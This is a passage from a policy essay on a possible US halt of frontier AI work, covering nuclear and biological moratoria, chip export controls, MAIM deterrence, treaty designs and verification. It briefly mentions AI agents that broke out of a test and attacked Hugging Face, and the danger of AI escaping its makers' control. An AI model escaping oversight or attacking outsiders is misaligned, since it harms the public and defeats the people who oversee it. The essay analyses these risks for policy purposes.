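Nikita Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in early July, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The website sakharov.space credits Sakharov with convincing Khrushchev to ban only the tests that others could monitor. That is generous to Sakharov, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders the previous autumn and American diplomats had offered a partial ban before. Kennedy's speech probably sped up an agreement that both governments already had reasons to want.

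The United States lost very little by this second halt. To win over the Joint Chiefs, the administration promised to continue testing underground, keep the laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve detection. Fallout fell sharply, but the arms race continued, and the United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty worked partly because both militaries had to give up so little.

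### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to do the same. The moratorium was meant to last until the end of the year, but he extended it several times.

Soviet military leaders feared that the United States would use the moratorium to improve its weapons, and the Reagan administration did carry out more than 20 tests during it. The administration argued that testing kept American weapons safe and reliable, that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of its own tests, and that existing methods could not detect every violation of a ban. It was also developing new weapons, which a ban would have delayed.

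In 1986 Gorbachev tried to answer the objection about cheating by letting the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up earthquake monitors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This would have been unthinkable a few years earlier, but it did not change Reagan's policy. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after a pause of almost nineteen months.

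Someone applying the relative-gains argument would have predicted the American response correctly, but would have been much less accurate about the harm to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union delayed some weapons development, but it still had tens of thousands of warheads, and nobody has shown that the pause gave the United States an advantage it could use. The Soviet Union also gained later, when American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988 and both countries ratified older treaties limiting the size of underground tests in 1990. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives the scientists who arranged the monitoring a good deal of credit for this change. Gorbachev was accepting inspections in other arms talks at the same time, so the moratorium's effect is hard to isolate.

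### The presidential initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range, ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He took bombers off alert and cancelled several new missiles. Bush ordered these steps, later called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, without a treaty and before he knew what the Soviet Union would do.

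This time, American officials worried less that Moscow would use its small nuclear weapons than that it would lose control of them. A failed coup in August had shown how weak the Soviet government was, and thousands of these weapons were scattered across republics that were about to become independent. A treaty would have been too slow, since the recent agreement on long-range weapons had taken nine years. Bush hoped that if he withdrew American weapons, Gorbachev would be able to bring the Soviet ones home.

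Gorbachev replied eight days later with a very similar list and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Boris Yeltsin added to the list in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The two sides took many thousands of warheads out of service, probably more than any arms treaty had removed by then.

The United States gave up weapons it had little use for. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, and many of the artillery shells had such a short range that they would have exploded in Germany. The main disadvantage appeared later. The initiatives included no inspections, American officials came to doubt that Russia had kept all its promises, and outside estimates now give Russia between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads against about 200 American ones. Still, the policy was hardly a mistake, because the warheads that worried Washington most had left the other former Soviet republics by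 mid-1992.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists the moratorium that failed in 1961 separately from the one that led to a treaty in 1963. For the hydrogen bomb, it describes the advisers' proposal.

| Case | Did the state need the weapon or tests for deterrence? | Could it see cheating? | How fast could it resume? | Did the rival have its own reason to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Probably not, given its atomic bombs | Large tests, yes; design work, no | Two to three years to a first test, on York's estimate | Little sign of one under Stalin |
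| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | Hardly at all | Slowly, after destroying its stocks | Very little |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Not in the short run | In the atmosphere, yes; small underground tests and preparations, often not | Two weeks underground, almost eight months in the atmosphere | Some, but it also wanted new weapons |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | No, since underground tests continued | Yes | Within months, by staying prepared | Yes: fallout, and fear after the Cuban crisis |
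| Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87 | Not in the short run | Mostly | Quickly | No, it wanted to keep testing |
| Tactical weapons, 1991 | Hardly | Poorly | Quickly for stored weapons, slowly for destroyed ones | Yes: money, and fear of losing its own weapons |

The rival's own interests seem to have mattered most. Moscow matched American restraint in 1963 and 1991, when it had good reasons to stop anyway, even though in 1991 neither side could properly check the other. Washington had no such reason in 1985 and did not match Soviet restraint, although monitoring had become easier. This suggests that stopping first works better when the rival is already inclined to stop than when it has to be persuaded.

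The state that stopped also never suffered a disaster, mainly because it kept enough other weapons to deter an attack. Even the Soviet deception over biological weapons did not give Moscow a safe way to strike. The worst practical setback, in 1961, lasted months.

Five hand-picked cases cannot give a success rate, however. One is not a halt, and all five involve the same two rivals, who already had nuclear weapons when they stopped. The cases are also well known partly because something dramatic followed. Successes are hard to count too, because the renunciation of biological weapons failed to restrain the Soviet Union but may have restrained many smaller countries.

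### What an AI halt shares with these cases, and what it lacks

During an AI halt, the United States would still have its nuclear weapons and the models it had already built. In this respect its position would be much the same as it was under Nixon in 1969. But Nixon's threat of nuclear retaliation was believable because a germ attack might have killed millions. No president could credibly threaten a nuclear strike over stolen designs or a series of hacked companies, so nuclear weapons would deter only the worst of what a Chinese lead might bring.

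Cheating on an AI halt would be harder to detect than a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Nuclear designers had to explode a bomb to be sure it worked, and other countries could observe the explosion. An AI lab can train and test a model inside a building without releasing anything a foreign aircraft could collect. A secret training run is more like a Soviet germ laboratory, which looked like a vaccine factory from outside, although the largest runs need far more electricity and equipment than a germ laboratory did.

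Early in a halt, a lab that kept its staff, chips and models could resume training within days or weeks, much sooner than the United States could restart atmospheric tests in 1961. As an equivalent of the 1963 promises, labs could keep their teams together during a halt with safety research and small experiments. But a short delay could matter more with AI. York could dismiss a gap of a few months because nuclear weapons took years to manufacture in quantity. A company can copy a finished model onto thousands of computers in a day, and if the model speeds up AI research, the country that has it may pull further ahead each month.

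The greatest difference from AI is that none of these weapons could escape its makers' control and pursue aims of its own. Physicists once feared something comparable. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts that early calculations by Edward Teller suggested a hydrogen bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. Better calculations in the summer of 1942 showed that it would not. Nobody has a calculation that could settle the question for AI. Accidents did kill or sicken people, at Sverdlovsk and at the American test of March 1954, which was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected and dropped fallout on inhabited islands. But the weapons did not resist efforts to deal with them.

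This difference makes a unilateral halt more attractive in one way. Giving up biological weapons removed some danger of accidents in the United States, but most of the benefit depended on what other countries did. Stopping an AI lab that was about to lose control of its system would protect Americans from that system even if China did nothing in return. If China's leaders believed that their own labs faced the same danger, they would also have their own reason to stop, as Moscow did in 1963 and 1991 but not in 1969. The Soviet record is discouraging on this point. The deaths at Sverdlovsk showed Soviet officials that their germs could kill their own citizens, yet the programme continued for more than a decade.

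The same difference makes it more dangerous when a rival continues. The American nuclear arsenal gave Soviet leaders a reason not to use the germs they had secretly made, but it would not deter an uncontrolled Chinese AI system. Threatening Beijing also could not prevent an accident that Beijing didn't expect.

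## Slowing the rival with export controls and threats

The United States could also try to hold China back while American labs wait. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei calls for tighter controls on China and argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up the American lead.

In the earlier example of how long to wait, if controls on China cut the chance of being overtaken from 20 to 10 percent after six months, and from 50 to 30 percent after a year, the value of a six-month delay would rise from 0.58 to 0.62, and that of a one-year delay from 0.48 to 0.59. Building at once was worth 0.50, so a one-year delay would become better than no delay.

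The available tools change different things, and some work much better during a halt than others.

| Tool | What it changes | Effect while American labs are halted |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and chipmaking controls | The time China needs to catch up | Continues for as long as China is short of chips |
| Limits on distillation | The time China needs to catch up | Small, because there are no new American models to copy |
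| Protection of model weights | The chance that China suddenly draws level | Large, because a stolen model would stay the best available |
| Threats to disable a project | China's willingness to try for dominance | Depends on whether the halted state can still find and disable the project |

### Chips and the machines that make them

The controls on chipmaking have probably achieved the most. 80,000 Hours explains that only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines for making the most advanced chips, and that the American and Dutch governments have kept them from China since 2019. Each machine is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running, so smuggling one is far harder than smuggling chips. AI chips also need very fast memory, and American rules have barred its sale to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese memory in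 only about 16 percent of this year's AI chips. The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

Finished chips are easier to move. The United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022, but in January 2026 it began considering applications to sell some of them, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Estimates of how many reach China illegally vary widely. The Institute for Progress attributes about a fifth of China's AI computing power to smuggled chips, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an Epoch AI estimate of around a third or more. It also describes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, which found that chips travelled mainly through shell companies, but also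 through research institutions and other Asian countries.

Enforcement has worked when governments have tried it. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent. But Chinese companies turned to other sources, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are just below the limits in the export rules.

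### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

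The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule against this on 16 November. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small cluster by frontier standards. The limit covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever they operate. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier must assume that a licence is required. Lin reports that centres already serving Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

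ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of all China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. On the earlier conversion of 3.25 months per doubling, losing that third would add about two months to the American lead before accounting for distillation. The delay looks longer when measured in computing power, because China would need seven months to replace the lost third if its supply doubles every year. In ChinaTalk's own model, which also measures delay in computing power, every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule actually stops would set China back by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

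So if the rule worked perfectly today, it would offset roughly two months of an American halt. It would offset more later, because Chinese companies had planned to rent many more chips. The Institute for Progress expected rented chips to reach a third of China's total supply by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The rule has several weaknesses. It exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, and according to ChinaTalk, a loose reading of this exemption could let Chinese companies use a great deal of computing power. It doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent computing power there. Intermediaries can hide the real customer. BIS will decide applications case by case and has published no criteria for doing so.

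Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power. BIS then supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. A data centre operator could therefore argue in court that BIS has exceeded its powers.

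Early reports suggest the rule is nonetheless having an effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot who thinks its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot is looking to rent chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs. Tencent's president told analysts that its model training would slow, according to Mint. Large companies like Tencent have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so smaller labs will suffer more. These reports cover only a few weeks, and several cite anonymous insiders.

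Chinese companies also rushed to secure overseas capacity once they expected the rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). A government that announced a halt and new controls months in advance would give its rival time to stock up.

Sceptics doubt that any of this preserves a lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington kept tightening its controls. Most other estimates of the gap are longer. In any case, Chinese labs were renting and smuggling American chips and copying American models at the time, so a shrinking gap doesn't show that the controls failed. Judging the controls would require knowing how large the gap would have been without them.

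### Distillation and theft

Most measures against distillation have come from AI companies. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI has testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

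If one lab blocks distillation, the distillers may just switch to a competitor's models. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company has begun to learn from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. This is a reason for the government to require safeguards from every frontier lab. A lab that loses paying customers because of its safeguards would also be less likely to drop those safeguards if its competitors had to accept the same loss.

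Blocking distillation would help much more during a slowdown than during a halt. If American labs ran at half speed and a quarter of China's speed came from following them, a seven-month lead would last about 19 months. Blocking everything China gains by following would extend that to 28 months. During a full halt, China would have nothing new to follow, so a block would only keep it from learning more from existing models.

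Theft of model weights is a different danger, because one success could wipe out the lead. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to attack a lab and describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best efforts of the most capable states. Labs can reduce the danger by giving fewer people and machines access to the weights. A halt would make this easier, since fewer researchers would need to work with the newest model. It is hard to measure how well a lab's defenses work, because a careful thief leaves no trace.

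The November rule also formally abolished a Biden-era requirement for a licence to send certain model weights abroad, which BIS had already said it would not enforce, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The repeal makes little difference to theft, because a licence requirement only restrains people who comply with it.

Chip controls give Chinese labs more reason to steal models, because stealing a model saves the computing power needed to train one. But China would still need many chips to run a stolen model for millions of users or thousands of automated researchers, so the controls also limit what it could do with one.

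### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Export controls can slow a rival down, but they can't make it give up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a threat that might, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance before it can succeed, so none has much reason to try.

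Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the position of the state that is behind. If its rival builds superintelligence and controls it, the rival can dictate terms to everyone. If the rival loses control, the disaster may spread across borders. The state that is behind therefore has reason to stop the project either way. It can start with spying, then escalate to covert sabotage of a training run, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally physical strikes. They think great powers are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. To make it more stable, they want states to spell out these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, and share enough information to prevent an attack based on a mistake.

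This would weaken the relative-gains argument considerably. An American government that could disable a Chinese bid for dominance could halt its own labs without exposing itself to Chinese dominance. In the one-government example with *w* = 0.3, a threat that cut the chance of a successful Chinese project from 90 to 30 percent would lower the risk at which halting beats continuing from 73 to 38 percent. If China could likewise disable an American project, continuing would be worth less to Washington than it seems.

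Critics doubt the threat would work so neatly. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and an attack is usually obvious. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival has harmed anyone, relying on its own judgement of how advanced the rival's research project is.

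That judgement would be difficult, because a breakthrough in software might not change anything a satellite can see. Labs misjudge even their own systems, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a response to critics, that states don't need a perfect view, because a serious bid for superintelligence would need huge data centres and a large staff, which would give spies a lot to observe. This is convincing for a project that depends on scale, but less so for one that advances mostly through better methods.

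The threshold for an attack is vague too. The proposal's clearest trigger is AI that improves itself with little human involvement, but labs are handing their research over to AI gradually. If China attacked when AI did half of a lab's research, Washington might call it aggression against ordinary business. If China waited until AI did nearly all of the research, the attack might come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has often worked without a precise line, and that governments can clarify theirs by talking to each other. Uncertainty can make a state cautious, but it can also let each government believe that its own project hasn't crossed the threshold.

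The most serious objection is that an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. The government under attack might not know whether the sabotage was limited to AI or the start of a larger attack. A threat is also less believable if carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can begin with covert cyberattacks, well short of a missile strike, and that states would take some risk of escalation if the alternative were permanent domination. A state that expected domination probably would take that risk, but nobody knows whether American or Chinese leaders expect it. The earlier evidence suggests that a lead turns into dominance only under fairly special conditions.

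Past sabotage of nuclear programmes gives mixed evidence. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran did not respond with war, but it replaced the centrifuges and went on to install many more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more effort into a secret weapons programme, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer showed in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). An AI project might be easier to set back, because a large data centre takes a long time to replace, or harder, because a lab can keep copies of its model elsewhere.

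### Pressure against reassurance

Measures that slow China down make it harder to convince Beijing that an American slowdown is about safety. Chinese commentators already call pacing a form of containment, and they can cite American rules as evidence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the 2024 controls as aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. If Washington added a safety halt to a policy with those aims, Chinese officials would have good reason to be suspicious.

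The tools differ in how much suspicion they cause. Securing model weights takes nothing from China that it could claim a right to. Safeguards against distillation protect American property, which some Chinese scholars accept as a legitimate aim. Chip controls deny Chinese companies goods that others can buy, and hold back hospitals and carmakers as well as frontier labs. A threat to attack Chinese data centres would be the hardest to present as reassurance, although MAIM's supporters would say it also protects China from American dominance.

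Controls haven't ended cooperation so far. Three days after Washington announced the November rule, Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unusually warm meeting at which both sides promised more cooperation on AI. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that same week, but China evidently still had reasons to talk. However, a general promise of cooperation is much weaker than an agreement to stop training models.

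The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. UBS expects domestic chipmakers to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent last year, Mint reports. This share can be misleading because it rises when imports fall, even if domestic production doesn't grow. If a country makes 40 chips and imports 60, then loses 55 of the imports, its domestic share rises to 89 percent, but it has fewer than half as many chips as before. China also still has serious manufacturing problems. Only a fifth of the advanced memory made by the Chinese producer CXMT is usable.

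China also has reasons besides American controls to seek self-reliance. Beijing told its companies to hold off buying H200s even after Washington had approved their sale, to protect its own industry. Chinese companies have to divide scarce resources between better models now and protection against future sanctions, according to RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025). Money spent on adapting software to Huawei's chips can't train this year's model, so controls may slow China more at first than later. Lin reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term while China becomes less vulnerable to supply cuts over time. If Chan is right, controls would protect an American halt most if it came within the next year or two.

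Supporters of pressure argue that a rival with no prospect of winning has more reason to bargain, which is a good reply to the worry about reassurance. Amodei made a version of this argument in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that democracies secure a lead, partly by limiting their adversaries' access to chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for giving up the contest.

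The earlier two-country game supports the reply up to a point. In the version with a 40 percent risk from building alone, controls that cut China's chance of winning from 50 to 10 percent would lower its payoff from 0.325 to 0.185 when both countries race. Stopping alone is worth 0.18 to China, so it would then lose almost nothing by stopping, and a joint halt would still be worth 0.8 to it.

But this assumes that China values a safe American victory at 0.3. If its leaders think defeat would be as bad as catastrophe, racing is worth 0.05 to them and stopping alone is worth nothing, so they would keep racing unless they trusted Washington to stop too. Another reason for caution is that, in Stafford and colleagues' model, a capable laggard that hates losing takes more risks when it falls behind. Pressure could therefore make Beijing more willing to negotiate, but also more willing to take risks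 if the talks failed.

For pressure to produce an agreement, Beijing must also expect it to ease in return for restraint. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. If Chinese leaders think the chip controls will stay whatever they do, they have no reason to make concessions to have them lifted. American officials would have to be ready to restore some of China's access to chips, which would shorten the American lead. On the earlier figures, restoring all of China's rented computing power would reduce that lead by about two months, a small loss if China accepted real limits on its most dangerous work in exchange.

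## How assurances and parallel action could change the calculation

In the earlier two-country game, with a 40 percent risk of catastrophe from building alone, the United States does better by halting if China halts and by racing if China races. Its choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks China is to halt. An assurance is a promise, action or piece of evidence that makes a rival's restraint more believable. Some assurances also let a government halt with less confidence that its rival will.

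### How confident a government has to be

Let *R* be what a state gets if both halt, *T* if it races alone, *P* if both race and *S* if it halts alone. If the rival halts with probability *r*, halting is worth *rR* + (1 − *r*)*S* and racing is worth *rT* + (1 − *r*)*P*. The two are equal when *r* reaches the threshold

*r*\* = (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)]

A state does better by halting when the chance that its rival also halts is above (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)]. *P* − *S* is what the state loses by halting when its rival races, and *R* − *T* is what it gains by halting when its rival halts. With the earlier payoffs of 0.8 for *R*, 0.6 for *T*, 0.325 for *P* and 0.18 for *S*, this threshold is 0.145 / 0.345, or about 42 percent. An official who puts the chance of a Chinese halt at 30 percent should race, since racing is worth 0.41 and halting 0.37. At 60 percent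 the official should halt, since halting is worth 0.55 and racing 0.49.

The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | *R* | *T* | *P* | *S* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.18 | 42% |
| Building alone carries a 30% risk | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 64% |
| Building alone carries a 50% risk | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 27% |
| The state that halts has a better fallback | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 27% |
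| Each state has an even chance of catching a cheat in time | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 18% |

Halting alone does less harm if the state has a better fallback, such as labs that keep their staff and chips ready to resume. In the last row, a state that catches its rival racing goes back to work, and both end up in the race they would have had anyway. The threshold falls furthest here because cheating gains the rival less and does the other state less harm. By reducing the gain from cheating, good monitoring also makes the rival more likely to halt.

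Beijing also needs confidence in Washington, and its threshold may differ. Suppose American labs would win the race three times out of four. *P* is then about 0.41 for the United States and 0.24 for China, and the thresholds become 54 and 22 percent. The leader needs more confidence because it gives up a better position by stopping. But if Beijing valued a joint halt at only 0.7, because the halt would freeze China in second place, its threshold would rise to 37 percent.

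A rival's statements alone do little to raise confidence that it is willing to halt. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing is willing, and Beijing then declares that AI must stay under human control. If a willing government would say this 90 percent of the time and an unwilling one 80 percent, the estimate should rise only to 33 percent. Letting foreign inspectors into the largest Chinese data centres would be much better evidence. If a willing government would do so 80 percent of the time and an unwilling one 20 percent, the estimate should rise to 63 percent.

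### From small steps to a treaty

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build confidence before any negotiation, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government announces that it will take a series of steps to reduce tension. It names the first step and the date, invites the rival to respond in its own way, and acts on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing. Each step must be easy to observe and too small to endanger the country, which keeps its ability to retaliate. If the rival responds, the next step is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government resists that move and leaves the offer open. Kennedy's 1963 pledge on atmospheric nuclear tests is the usual example.

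Washington could announce that American labs would delay their largest training runs for a month, publish the test results that worried it, and invite China to do something comparable. This would risk about one month of a seven-month lead. Suppose a willing Beijing would respond to such a step 80 percent of the time and an unwilling one 40 percent. One response would raise Washington's estimate that Beijing is willing from 30 to 46 percent, just over the threshold in the main example, and a second would raise it to 63 percent. However, an unwilling government can match small steps with little sacrifice and then drop out when a step requires a larger one. Later responses are good evidence only if the steps require increasing sacrifice.

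A promise to stop if the rival stops is less risky than stopping first. Washington could declare that American labs will halt within 30 days of a verified Chinese halt. The United States would lose nothing if China refused, but for that reason the offer would give Beijing little evidence of American intentions. Each government could also wait for the other to move. Agreeing on a common date would solve that problem, provided each could check that the other had stopped on time.

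Companies also make conditional promises, and a badly chosen condition can make such a promise useless. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

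This condition is the relative-gains argument in a company's own rules. It protects Anthropic from stopping alone while others pass it, the danger that *S* measures. But it depends on Anthropic's lead, not on whether its competitors also hold back. If every lab adopted it, none would have to stop in a close race, even if all of them thought the race too dangerous. A promise by each lab to stop if the others stop would let them all stop.

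Governments can also agree in advance to stop if a specified trigger occurs. This is easier to accept because nobody gives up anything today. The trigger could be a capability, such as a model that can do most of a lab's research unaided, or an incident, such as an agent breaking out of a test and attacking outsiders. Under an incident trigger, the attack on Hugging Face might have obliged both countries to suspend similar tests until investigators had explained it.

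Capability triggers depend on tests that nobody fully trusts, and a lab can delay a test whose result it fears. Incident triggers take effect only after something has gone wrong, and they give labs a reason to hide accidents. Computing power is easier to measure, but the amount a dangerous model needs keeps falling. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which any project using more than a set amount would face audits of its models, information security and management, overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes.

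The most detailed plan for a full halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses:

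- A run above 10²⁴ operations is illegal.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- A smaller run needs no permission.

Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At about 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would take five years to reach the upper limit and 18 days to reach the lower one. The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. It would first sanction violators and could then disrupt their projects.

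This halt would be far stricter than any discussed so far, and it might last for decades. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the permitted compute to train, so labs could not legally repeat even that run. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist. They also don't recommend that the United States stop alone, because they think a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Their draft includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building, as any real negotiation would have to.

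A treaty also needs terms for how it will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most only described how a state could leave. For AI, he recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out what would make further development safe, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

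Finke suggests that the treaty require four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty began building one, the members would have time to respond. States are more likely to join if they have the right to withdraw, and a rival that gives four months' notice is much less dangerous than one that cheats.

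### How one state could check another's halt

CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board in which verification includes independent checks on how developers train a model, what the model can do, and whether they tested it properly. Verifying a halt requires less, because inspectors need to establish only that nobody is training a better model.

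Inspectors could confirm that a data centre had shut down by reading its electricity meter, but a halt would probably let companies go on serving customers with existing models. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because much of that training consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

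*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computing is what its owner claims and that no important computing is undeclared. Both tasks start with a count of chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Existing chips are harder to count, and they include smuggled ones whose owners have good reason to hide them.

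| Method | What it can show during a halt | Available now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a country has, and where | Partly | Smuggled and older chips may be missing |
| Power readings | Whether a known site is doing more than it declares | Partly | Matching power use to a particular program needs more research |
| Inspections | What staff and machines at a site are doing | Yes, with consent | Hosts fear for their secrets |
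| On-chip and network monitoring | Which programs ran on a chip | Not reliably | Each side must trust the hardware |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Yes | Staff may be loyal, frightened or good liars |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and orders | Yes | Agencies can't easily show others their evidence |

Baker and colleagues arrange the main options for verifying compliance in six layers, each of which could eventually work without the others. One uses security features inside the chips, another uses external taps on the cables between chips, and a third uses external sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think only these three could give some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until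 researchers solve a list of hardware and software problems. That assessment dates from July 2025, before formal peer review, and draws partly on 18 interviews with experts.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups the methods by how much the suspected state must cooperate. Satellites and spies need little or no permission, inspectors need access, and hardware methods need rules about the chips. In practice, a government would start with satellites and spies and ask for the others if something looked wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency already combines several methods to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each one as a possible model for AI.

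There are other precedents for verifying a halt. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse, although no member has ever used this power. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run would need at least as much encouragement, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the engineer's whole family.

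### Catching a cheat in time

Detecting a rival's cheating is useful only if the state still has time to respond before the rival gains a dangerous lead.

Suppose both countries halt while the United States is seven months ahead, and each would consider a ten-month lead by the other dangerous. Inspectors need four months to find a secret training programme, officials need one to confirm the finding and agree on a response, and the halted labs need one more to resume work, for a total of six months.

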